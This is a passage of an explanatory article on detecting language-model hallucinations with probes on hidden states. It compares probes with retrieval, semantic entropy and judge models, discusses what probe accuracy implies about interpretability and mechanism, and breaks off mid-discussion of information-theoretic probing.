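# Reading a language model's internal states to judge its outputs: what probes detect and what they explain

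## Internal states, hallucinations and probes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. This produces fluent sentences whether or not they are true. Researchers call a fluent output a hallucination if it is false or if the source it should be based on does not support it.

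A language model computes a very large number of intermediate values before it produces each token, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can record them. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict from those values whether an answer is false. Many of them argue that probes give a better and more interpretable basis for trust than checking the finished text. But a probe might predict hallucinations well and still reveal nothing about what caused them. Much of the dispute over these methods is about how much a probe's predictions help explain hallucinations, and whether people need that explanation to trust a model's answers.

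### From a question to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. Suppose a user types "The capital of Australia is". The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, in this case perhaps five, one per word. For each token, the model looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) in a table learned in training. The length of the list depends on the model. In Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, which is typical for a small open model.

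Each layer changes each vector in two steps, attention and then a feed-forward block. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe both as additions. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes

$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \text{FeedForward}(h')$$

Attention is the only step in which tokens affect each other. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At the token "is", a head assigns a weight to every token so far, and the weights sum to 1. It then multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix and adds the weighted results to the vector at "is". A head that puts most of its weight on "Australia" moves information about Australia to the end of the sentence. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It compares the vector with a large set of learned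 patterns and, for each one that matches, adds a learned vector in proportion to the match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that attention mostly routes and combines information across tokens, while the feed-forward blocks often retrieve facts.

Each layer's two steps add to the vector without replacing it, so after layer 20 the vector at "is" equals its starting value plus forty additions. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token after one layer is a hidden state. A five-token prompt passing through 32 layers produces 160 hidden states, or 655,360 numbers.

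The model makes its prediction from the last token's vector after the last layer. A token's vector can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens, so the final position is the only one with access to the whole prompt. Another learned matrix converts that vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

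In a made-up example with only three possible tokens, the logits are 5.0 for "Sydney", 4.5 for "Canberra" and 3.0 for "Melbourne", which give probabilities of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. A program that always takes the most likely token will answer "Sydney", which is false. A program that picks a token at random according to these probabilities will answer "Canberra" about a third of the time. Either way, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again to get the next one.

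Internal states, or activations, are the numbers a model computes between reading its input and choosing the next token. They include the hidden states, the attention weights, the vectors that each head and feed-forward block adds, and the pattern matches inside the feed-forward blocks. The learned matrices are not internal states, because they stay the same for every prompt. Logits and probabilities are a borderline case because they meet the definition but are also the model's output in numerical form. Users can sometimes obtain them without access to anything earlier, so detection studies tend to treat them as a separate, more accessible baseline for probes to beat. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) sort methods for estimating a model's uncertainty by whether they measure the additions that components make, the hidden states, the token probabilities,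 or the meanings of the finished answers. Most of what follows concerns hidden states.

### Two kinds of hallucination, and the labels behind a detector

The word "hallucination" covers two different failures. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes factuality failures, where the output makes a false claim about the world, from faithfulness failures, where the output is inconsistent with a source the model was given. An output can have either failure without the other. If the prompt includes a document that wrongly gives Sydney as Australia's capital, and the user asks what the document says, "Sydney" is faithful but false, and "Canberra" is true but unfaithful.

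Unfaithful outputs can contradict the source or add information it doesn't contain. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. One summary states that the regulator rejected the vaccine. Another states that China started testing a COVID-19 vaccine, which may well be true but isn't mentioned in the article.

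The taxonomy calls the contradiction "intrinsic" and the addition "extrinsic". These terms are common, but their definitions vary. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses "intrinsic" for anything that the supplied text fails to support, which would include the COVID-19 summary. It uses "extrinsic" only for claims unsupported by what should have been in the model's training data. It is safer to say whether an answer is false about the world or unsupported by a document.

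What a detector detects depends on the rule used to label each example answer as a hallucination or not, and these rules vary a lot. Agnimo and colleagues use four datasets, each with its own rule. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) uses a much cruder rule on the trivia dataset TriviaQA.

| Dataset | What counts as a hallucination or error | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
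| RAGTruth | A response with at least one passage that conflicts with the supplied text or lacks support in it | Human annotators |
| PreciseWikiQA | A wrong short answer to a question generated from a Wikipedia page | A language model with a reference answer |
| LongWiki | A long answer that scores below 0.5 on a measure combining the share and the number of supported claims | A language model with retrieved Wikipedia passages |
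| NonExistentRefusal | An answer that goes along with a question about something invented | A language model |
| TriviaQA, in Mrykhin and Malykh | A short answer that fails a text match with the reference answer | String comparison |

A response can be true in every sentence and still count as a hallucination under the RAGTruth rule. A text match will accept "Sydney, not Canberra" if the reference answer is "Canberra". When a model gets a trivia question wrong, the label does not show whether the fact was missing from its training data or was there but the model failed to produce it. Those look like quite different failures, and it's not obvious that the same internal signal should accompany both.

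Some probes are trained on labels made without checking whether the model's answers are true. One family uses labels based on semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. These probes estimate disagreement among answers. If a model gives the same false answer every time, its semantic entropy is low, and even a probe that reproduced its labels perfectly would not flag the answer.

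Most of the literature is about incorrect answers, and far less is about answers that a source document doesn't support. Liang and colleagues surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty and found that 146 evaluated it against whether the answer was correct and 11 against whether a source supported the answer.

### The linear probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines the general method: take a trained model, record its internal representations of some inputs, and train a second classifier to predict a property of interest from them. The property can be a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a review or the falsity of an answer. The usual classifier is a linear probe. For hallucination it has the form

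$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid then maps $w \cdot h + b$ to a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the answer is a hallucination. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the probe has only 4,097 learned values.

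In a toy example, a model's hidden states have three numbers, and a trained probe has $w = (1.0, -0.5, 2.0)$ and $b = -1.0$. After the model answers "Sydney", the hidden state is $(0.9, -0.2, 0.8)$. The weighted sum is $0.9 + 0.1 + 1.6 = 2.6$, adding $b$ gives 1.6, and the sigmoid of 1.6 gives $p = 0.83$. After the model answers "Canberra", the hidden state is $(0.4, 1.2, -0.3)$. The weighted sum is $0.4 - 0.6 - 0.6 = -0.8$, adding $b$ gives $-1.8$, and the sigmoid gives $p = 0.14$.

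The probe gives a score of exactly 0.5 to hidden states for which $w \cdot h + b = 0$. In three dimensions, these states form a plane. The weight vector $w$ is at right angles to that plane and points towards the side where the probe predicts hallucination. When researchers speak of a "direction" for truth or falsehood in a model's activations, they mean the direction of a vector like $w$.

To find $w$ and $b$, researchers put many questions to the model, record a hidden state for each answer and label the answer 1 if it is a hallucination and 0 if it is correct. Training then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise an average penalty, which is $-\log p$ for a hallucinated answer and $-\log(1-p)$ for a correct one. In the example, "Sydney" has a penalty of 0.18 when labelled as a hallucination. If the labeller had marked it correct by mistake, the penalty would be 1.78, and training would shift the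 weights to lower the score of answers like it. For an answer with label $y$, training changes $w$ by a small multiple of $(y - p)h$, so $w$ moves towards the hidden states of hallucinated answers and away from those of correct ones. Training does not change the language model itself. Mrykhin and Malykh trained on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, used another 1,000 to choose settings, and kept 17,944 for the final test.

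One of those settings is which layer to probe. A model with 32 layers produces 32 hidden states for every token, and there is little theory to guide the choice. A common approach is to train a probe at each layer and keep the one that does best on the validation questions, as Mrykhin and Malykh did for their linear probe. Other methods fix a layer in advance or combine all the layers.

The choice of token changes what a probe can detect. A probe that reads the hidden state at "is", before any answer exists, can only make a forecast. If the program draws its tokens at random, the same hidden state can come before "Sydney" on one run and "Canberra" on the next, so a probe at that position can't tell the two runs apart and can at best estimate the odds of an error. A probe that reads a token after the answer can also use information about the chosen words. Researchers can probe an old response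 by feeding it back through the model and recording the values the model computes. Agnimo and colleagues recovered token probabilities for RAGTruth this way because the human annotations belong to existing responses.

Probing began in 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio introduced the term "probe" in their 2016 paper on image-recognition networks, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate linear classifier at each layer to predict what the picture showed, without altering the network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. Over the next few years, language researchers used the same method to look for syntax and word meaning in hidden states. Work on truthfulness followed in 2022 and 2023. Kadavath and colleagues worked on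 predicting whether a model will know an answer, while Burns and colleagues and Azaria and Mitchell worked on predicting whether a statement is true.

### Scoring a detector

Most studies report a detector's quality as its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of hallucinations the detector catches against the share of correct answers it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lenient. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

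Suppose a probe scores three hallucinated answers at 0.83, 0.60 and 0.35, and four correct answers at 0.70, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.14. Pairing each hallucination with each correct answer gives twelve pairs. The hallucination at 0.83 outscores all four correct answers, the one at 0.60 outscores three, and the one at 0.35 outscores two. The hallucination has the higher score in nine of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

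This calculation uses no threshold, but anyone who deploys the probe has to pick one, and the choice greatly changes what gets flagged. Flagging everything above 0.75 catches one of the three hallucinations and raises no false alarms. Flagging everything above 0.30 catches all three, but also flags two of the four correct answers. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten leaves it at 0.75, though a threshold of 0.5 would then flag nothing. Whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of error depends on calibration, which has to be measured separately. A perfectly calibrated detector can still be useless, because giving every answer a score equal to the overall error rate is perfectly calibrated but can't separate hallucinations from correct answers. Of the 146 papers on correctness in the survey by Liang and colleagues, 81 report only ranking measures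 such as AUROC.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are. At the threshold of 0.30, the probe flagged every hallucination and half of the correct answers. If those rates held for 1,000 new answers, ten of them hallucinated, the probe would flag all ten plus 495 correct answers, so about 2% of its flags would be right. Partly for this reason, Agnimo and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which tracks the share of flags that are right as the detector catches more of the errors. A constant score always has an AUROC of 0.5, but its area under the precision–recall curve equals the error rate, which is 0.01 in this example.

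## Why internal states are said to be better grounds for trust than external checks

Someone who doubts the answer "Sydney" can check it without a probe by looking it up, asking the model again several times, or asking a second model to judge it. These checks are external because they don't read the model's internal states. Most arguments for probes start from what such checks lack. Supporters of internal methods argue that a probe needs no outside source, takes very little compute, can give a warning before the model finishes its answer, picks up information that the output omits, and shows where an error comes from. Only the last of these claims is about understanding the model, and the other four could be true even if nobody understood how the probe worked.

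### How external checks work, and what they miss

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes checking by retrieval as three steps. Software splits the output into separate factual claims, compares each claim with an outside source, and combines the results into one score. In an example from *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's output gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25%. The checker retrieves the bank's latest figure, which is 5.00%, and flags the answer. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) rates such checks as highly precise when evidence is available, but notes that they add delay and perform worse when retrieval has gaps. The checker can't verify a claim that no document covers.

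Repeated sampling needs no documents. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had models answer each question ten times. They put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one meaning, and then calculated the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version,

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

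where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If six of the ten answers are Sydney and four are Canberra, the semantic entropy is 0.67 (using natural logarithms). If all ten are Sydney, it is 0.

The method finds arbitrary errors, which change from one run to the next. For example, a model may name the right target of the drug sotorasib on one run and a wrong one on another. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned in training. It can also raise false alarms. In one of their examples, the grouping step treated answers giving the same date as different in meaning because one gave only the year and another included the day.

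A judge is a second language model whose prompt contains the question, the answer and often a reference answer or source document. It returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. This requires another model call, and a judge without a reference can rely only on its own training. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of similar size and found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A judge without a reference may therefore lack the same facts as the model it judges.

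### No outside source, low cost and an early warning

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) claims only that a probe avoids outside sources when the system is in use. Retrieval then needs a live index and a judge needs a second model, while a trained probe needs only values that the model computes anyway. Training the probe still requires labeled answers, and the labels in that study came from text matching, semantic similarity scores and a judge model. In *DRIFT* (2026), Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues labeled training answers by using GPT-4o to compare each one with a reference answer.

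A probe relies on outside information supplied in advance, which can go out of date. Suppose the Bank of Canada changes its interest rate. If an unmodified model receives the same prompt and gives the same answer as before, it will compute the same hidden states, so the probe's score won't change even though the answer is now false.

Probes have a clearer advantage in how little computation they need. Bhatnagar and colleagues put the extra computation for their detector at less than 0.1% of what the model uses for a single token, though they report no measured times. The figure looks right for their smallest detector, which has about 3 million learned values, compared with roughly 7 billion in one of the models they tested. Their largest has 37 million, which is nearer 0.5%, and the versions that read every token of the question need more still. All of them need far less computation than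 generating the ten answers that semantic entropy requires.

Some internal methods need more computing resources. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, read several layers at every token, which took so much memory that they could only analyse text after the fact. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026), a probe avoided the extra computation of repeated sampling and caught a larger share of hallucinations than the external checks, but it had lower precision and overall accuracy. Saving computation also only helps people who have access to the model's internal states. Someone using a chat assistant through a website can look up an interest rate but can't run a probe, so they would have to trust the score the company reports.

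The other practical argument is timing, since a check on a finished answer can't start until the model has written it. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained detectors that read only the question, so that a system could pass risky questions to a stronger model straight away. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the question-only detector had an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.940 for a version that also read the answer and 0.785 for semantic entropy. The question-only detector beat semantic entropy in eleven of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

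Farquhar and colleagues found the reverse. Across 30 combinations, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.687 for a classifier trained on the final hidden state. Their classifier was a plain logistic regression, whereas Bhatnagar and colleagues used larger detectors on middle layers and reported the best layer for each result. The two studies don't settle which approach is generally more accurate, but they leave little doubt that a useful warning can come before the answer.

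An early warning may not have to come from internal states, because software can read a half-finished text too. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.787 for predicting failure from the hidden state at the first step of a model's written reasoning, which is 0.197 higher than a classifier that read the words of that step. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states scored 0.758 on responses that had not yet stated an answer after 48 tokens, and a simple classifier of the text scored 0.641. But across questions, hidden states in that study did not beat every method of reading the visible text, so some of the information that seems to be only in hidden states may also be in the text.

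### Information that the output omits

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *INSIDE* that a model inevitably loses information about meaning when it turns its internal states into tokens. This must be true in a basic sense, since thousands of numbers go into the choice of one token. The loss matters for trust only if the lost information would help to identify errors.

The best evidence that internal states would be better grounds for trust than external checks comes from *Inside-Out* by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025). They gave three models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For each question, they paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured how often a scoring method ranked the correct one higher, which is much like calculating an AUROC for that question. They compared a linear probe with three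 scores based on token probabilities, including the probability of the token "True" when the prompt asks whether an answer is correct.

The probe ranked answers better in all three models. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

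However, unlike the probability scores, the probe had learned from labelled examples. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) also used labelled examples to train classifiers on the answer, its format, its full text, the prompt, and signals from token probabilities and repeated samples. They combined these classifiers into one detector and measured how much adding hidden states improved it. The tasks came from cybersecurity. When Llama had to produce the catalogue number of a known weakness or attack technique, hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.971 to 0.975, but there was little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions, they raised it from 0.769 to 0.808.

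Hidden states improved the combined detector on both tasks, but by much less than their AUROCs of 0.915 and 0.792 when used alone might suggest. However, the combined detector also uses repeated sampling, the extra computation that a probe is supposed to avoid. When Li and colleagues removed the sampling and probability signals, hidden states added more.

Even without repeated sampling, a model's numerical outputs, or logits, contain more information than its visible answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about images. From the highest-scoring logits alone, the researchers could recover details absent from the questions, such as what an object was made of.

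Ashuach and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states contain information about its own correctness that another model's states lack. They trained one probe on the answering model's hidden states and another on a different model's hidden states for the same questions, both to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. On the full test sets, the other model's states generally worked about as well. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Much of what these probes detect is therefore probably the difficulty of the question, with a smaller part specific to the model's own memory.

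Gupta and Buscaldi got a similar result by having one model read another's text. The reading model, with 1.7 billion parameters, located the starts of hallucinated passages about as well as the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote them did from its own internal states. They call this result preliminary because the test contained only 57 such starts.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests why internal states might hold little information about correctness that isn't available from outside the model. A model determines whether it refuses a question, so its states must encode that decision. Whether its answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent correctness at all. In that study, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt.

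### HaluProbe and the claim to be "more interpretable"

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *What are Models Thinking about?* that external methods act after the model has generated its text and so do not explain where hallucinations come from. They call internal methods "more interpretable" and present HaluProbe, a framework that extracts readings from three stages of the model's computation.

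The stages called understanding, query and generation are attention, the feed-forward blocks and the logits under new names. Every layer performs "understanding" and "query" in turn, although the names suggest that a model first understands a prompt, then looks something up, then writes.

Two of the features come from attention weights. If $\alpha_i$ is the weight that one head at token $t$ gives to token $i$, then

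$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\sum_{i<t} \alpha_i}{\sum_{i \le t} \alpha_i}, \qquad \text{attention entropy} = -\sum_{i \le t} \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$$

The lookback ratio is the share of a token's attention that goes to earlier tokens. Because attention weights sum to 1, the ratio equals 1 minus the weight that the token places on itself. An earlier detector, Lookback Lens, instead compared attention to the supplied context with attention to newly generated words. Wang and colleagues interpret their ratio similarly, and suggest that a low value may mean the model is using the context too little.

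Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. With four tokens, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17, and four equal weights give the maximum of 1.39.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each feature. The table gives the classifiers' accuracies for Llama-2-7B on HaluEval, which they used for factual errors, and on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, where a hallucination is something the article doesn't support. The last column gives the accuracies when they trained on the summaries and tested on HaluEval.

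| Feature | What a person can read from it | HaluEval | News summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | Share of attention on earlier tokens | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Attention entropy | How widely attention is spread | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Raw hidden state | Nothing obvious | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Lowest token probability | Confidence in the least likely token | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
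| Joint token probability | Confidence in the whole answer | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Guessing would score about 0.5 on either dataset. The lookback ratio supports the claim best because it has a plain meaning and is fairly accurate. The raw hidden state is about as accurate on HaluEval, but nobody can say what its individual numbers mean. Attention entropy is easy to describe but not much better than guessing.

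Even the lookback ratio is harder to interpret than it sounds, since Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads and each has its own ratio. In Wang and colleagues' results, plots of a feature were also a poor guide to how well a classifier could use it. When they plotted the ratios for HaluEval, the curves for factual and hallucinated answers overlapped, and they concluded that the feature did not separate the two effectively. Their classifier still reached 0.75 with it. The plots for attention entropy did show a difference, but the classifier reached only 0.60 with that feature.

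Someone who sees only a high attention entropy also can't tell whether the model is inventing something or reading a helpful document. Wang and colleagues found higher entropy in hallucinated answers than in factual ones, and they describe dispersed attention as a hallmark of hallucination. But when they added the correct information to the prompt and looked only at correct answers, entropy rose there too, presumably in part because there were more tokens to attend to.

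The transfer results count more against the explanation, that models hallucinate because they neglect the context, than against the detector. A lookback-ratio classifier trained on summaries scored 0.83 on summaries but 0.54 on HaluEval, and one trained on HaluEval scored 0.75 there but 0.57 on summaries. If neglect of the context were a general cause of hallucination, the same pattern should appear in both datasets. A narrower explanation fits better, because a summariser has an article to look back at, while a model answering from memory often has nothing comparable. The lookback ratio may therefore help explain unfaithful summaries but do very little to explain false answers.

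The lookback ratio was also the slowest feature to compute, at 3.27 seconds per token compared with 0.09 for the last hidden state, although the paper presents its timings as unfinished. Combining all the features in one classifier, over windows of four tokens, gave the best accuracies, 0.87 on HaluEval and 0.85 on summaries, but lost most of the readability of a single feature.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

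"Interpretable" can mean that a person can say what a feature measures, that a person can trace a detector's result to the evidence behind it, or that the method explains why the model made the error. A method can easily be interpretable in one of these senses but not the others. The arguments for internal states mostly establish the first sense, and only for some features.

A linear probe does allow some tracing. In the earlier toy example, the third number in the hidden state contributed 1.6 of the weighted sum of 2.6 for "Sydney". With lookback ratios, the trace might end at a head in layer 20 whose attention weights on earlier tokens were lower than usual. In both cases, the trace ends at a number inside the model and contains nothing about Australia that a user could check.

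A low lookback ratio alone doesn't explain why a model wrote a false summary. The model may have neglected the article and invented a detail as a result, or it may have started an invented clause for some other reason and then needed little from the article to finish it. The readings would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the model's attention and see whether the summary changed, but Wang and colleagues only compared readings.

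Bhatnagar and colleagues are more careful about the causes of errors. They write that their detector can catch errors caused by missing knowledge, but not systematic errors from incorrect training data or logical errors during reasoning. However, they label all wrong answers the same way, so the detector's score alone doesn't identify the cause of an error.

The other arguments don't fill this gap. Needing no outside source, using little compute and giving an early warning are useful, but they have nothing to do with interpretability in any of the three senses. The evidence for hidden knowledge doesn't help either, since the probe in that work reads raw hidden states.

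If interpretability means being able to trace the reasons for a verdict, external checks are often more interpretable than probes. A user who sees 4.25% in an answer and 5.00% on the central bank's page can inspect the reason for doubting the answer, and reject it if the page is old or about a different rate. Semantic entropy produces a set of conflicting answers that anyone can read. A judge can write down its objection, which may be wrong but can be challenged. To label their data, Wang and colleagues prompted the judge to explain its verdict and list the exact phrases that were wrong, but a probe trained on those labels returns only a score.

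External checks don't explain the model any better. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* attributes the interest-rate error to either outdated knowledge or a failure to use retrieved material, and comparing the answer with the bank's figure doesn't show which. That may not matter to someone who only wants the current rate, but trusting a deployed system may require knowing the cause.

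### Opposite weaknesses

Written reasoning is another kind of evidence that a user can read. Many models write out intermediate steps before an answer, and a checker can look for contradictions or bad logic in them. Song, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency*, argue that such checks and internal probes fail on opposite tasks. A chain of reasoning can be perfectly coherent and start from a false fact, while a model can be confident in a calculation that contains a mistake. They tested both kinds of detector on factual questions (TruthfulQA and TriviaQA) and on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B:

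| Detector | What it reads | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | Hidden states | 0.793 | 0.815 | 0.704 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.597 | 0.624 | 0.597 |
| V-STaR | Written reasoning | 0.639 | 0.711 | 0.766 |
| Song and colleagues' combination | Both | 0.840 | 0.857 | 0.792 |

"Fail" is too strong for some of these numbers. The contrast is also based on HaloScope and V-STaR, and doesn't hold for internal methods in general, since SAPLMA also reads hidden states and is weak on all three datasets. But it fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that a model's own states had an advantage on facts and none in mathematics, and Bhatnagar and colleagues' statement that their detector can't catch errors of logic.

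The combined detector was the most accurate on every dataset, which is a good reason to use both kinds of evidence. But using both may have a drawback. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that prompting a model to write out its reasoning can weaken existing hallucination detectors, and suggests that the added reasoning changes the internal states those detectors use.

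## What a successful probe does and does not imply

Suppose a probe gives "The capital of Australia is Sydney" a hallucination score of 0.83, and its scores have a high AUROC on thousands of other answers. The AUROC is direct evidence only that falsehood is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the model's hidden states better than chance. It is compatible with three stronger conclusions but is not direct evidence for them. The first is that the probe detects falsehood itself, rather than something that usually goes with it, such as an obscure subject. The second is that the model uses what the probe detects when it generates text. The third and strongest is that the signal is part of the mechanism that produced "Sydney".

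| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Falsehood is decodable | Better-than-chance predictions on new answers |
| The probe reads falsehood and not a correlate | Good predictions on data where the likely correlates no longer go with falsehood |
| The model uses what the probe reads | Changing that part of the state changes the output as predicted, and equally large changes elsewhere do not |
| The signal belongs to the mechanism behind the error | An account of the steps from the prompt to the false answer, with interventions that test each step |

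Evidence that a model uses the signal a probe detects doesn't show what that signal represents. A model might rely heavily on how familiar a subject is. If the probe detects this familiarity rather than falsehood, intervening on the probe's direction would still change the model's answers.

Showing that a model uses some information also doesn't explain how it arrives at its answer. Part of the hidden state at "is" presumably encodes that the sentence is about Australia. If researchers changed that part to encode Canada, the model would probably name a Canadian city, which would show that it uses this information. But the same information is present when the model correctly answers "Canberra", so it can't explain why the model answered "Sydney". Barez and colleagues add that an intervention can produce the expected behaviour through an unintended route, so they treat a successful intervention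 as evidence of influence and not as an explanation.

### Why decodability is weak evidence

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information from an early layer can remain there long after the last layer that uses it. Barez and colleagues call this "leftover" information. A probe can detect it as easily as information that determines the answer.

Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so knowing the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' representations. Belinkov also cites several studies in which probes did well on networks with randomised weights. Such networks haven't learned anything, but their vectors still depend on the input, and a probe can use that.

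The other problem is that a flexible probe may do most of the computation itself. A probe with its own hidden layers might learn which words tend to appear in false answers and use the model's internal states only as a record of the words.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the structure it is supposed to find. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. No rule of grammar predicts these labels. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They then defined

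$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

These are their results, in percentage points, for probes on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units labelled parts of speech slightly better than the linear probe, but it learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence, though that probe still memorised enough to score 71.2% on the arbitrary labels.

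Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's second layer were 0.6 points less accurate than those on the first, but they were more selective, with a selectivity of 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that relies on memorising. This matters for hallucination studies because they often pick the layer with the highest validation score.

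Control tasks can't be applied directly to hallucinations. Belinkov points out that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. If every question appears only once, random labels on the training questions don't help a probe predict the labels on the test questions, so every probe will score at chance on the control task, however good it is at memorising. The control task is informative only if the random labels are assigned to something that recurs, such as the subject of the question.

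*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers insert it into another run. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC was about 0.28 higher than that of the shuffled-label probes in a Llama model and about 0.26 higher in a Qwen model, so the real probes must have used information besides position.

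### Simple or complex probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, disagreed with the preference for simple probes. They argued that the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, which is how much a representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty an ideal decoder would still have after seeing it. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a real probe's average penalty on new examples, $H_q(T \mid R)$, can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, apart from sampling error.

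If half the answers in a set are false, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. A linear probe with an average penalty of 0.6 bits shows that the states contain at least 0.4 bits of information about falsehood, and a larger probe with a penalty of 0.3 bits shows that they contain at least 0.7. The larger probe gives the better estimate. In these terms, its lower penalty can't come from the probe alone, because no probe can predict new labels from states that contain no information about them. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy.

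They also saw that this makes the question of whether information is present almost trivial. According to the data-processing inequality, processing can't create information. If the states $R$ are computed from a text $X$, then

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;X)$$

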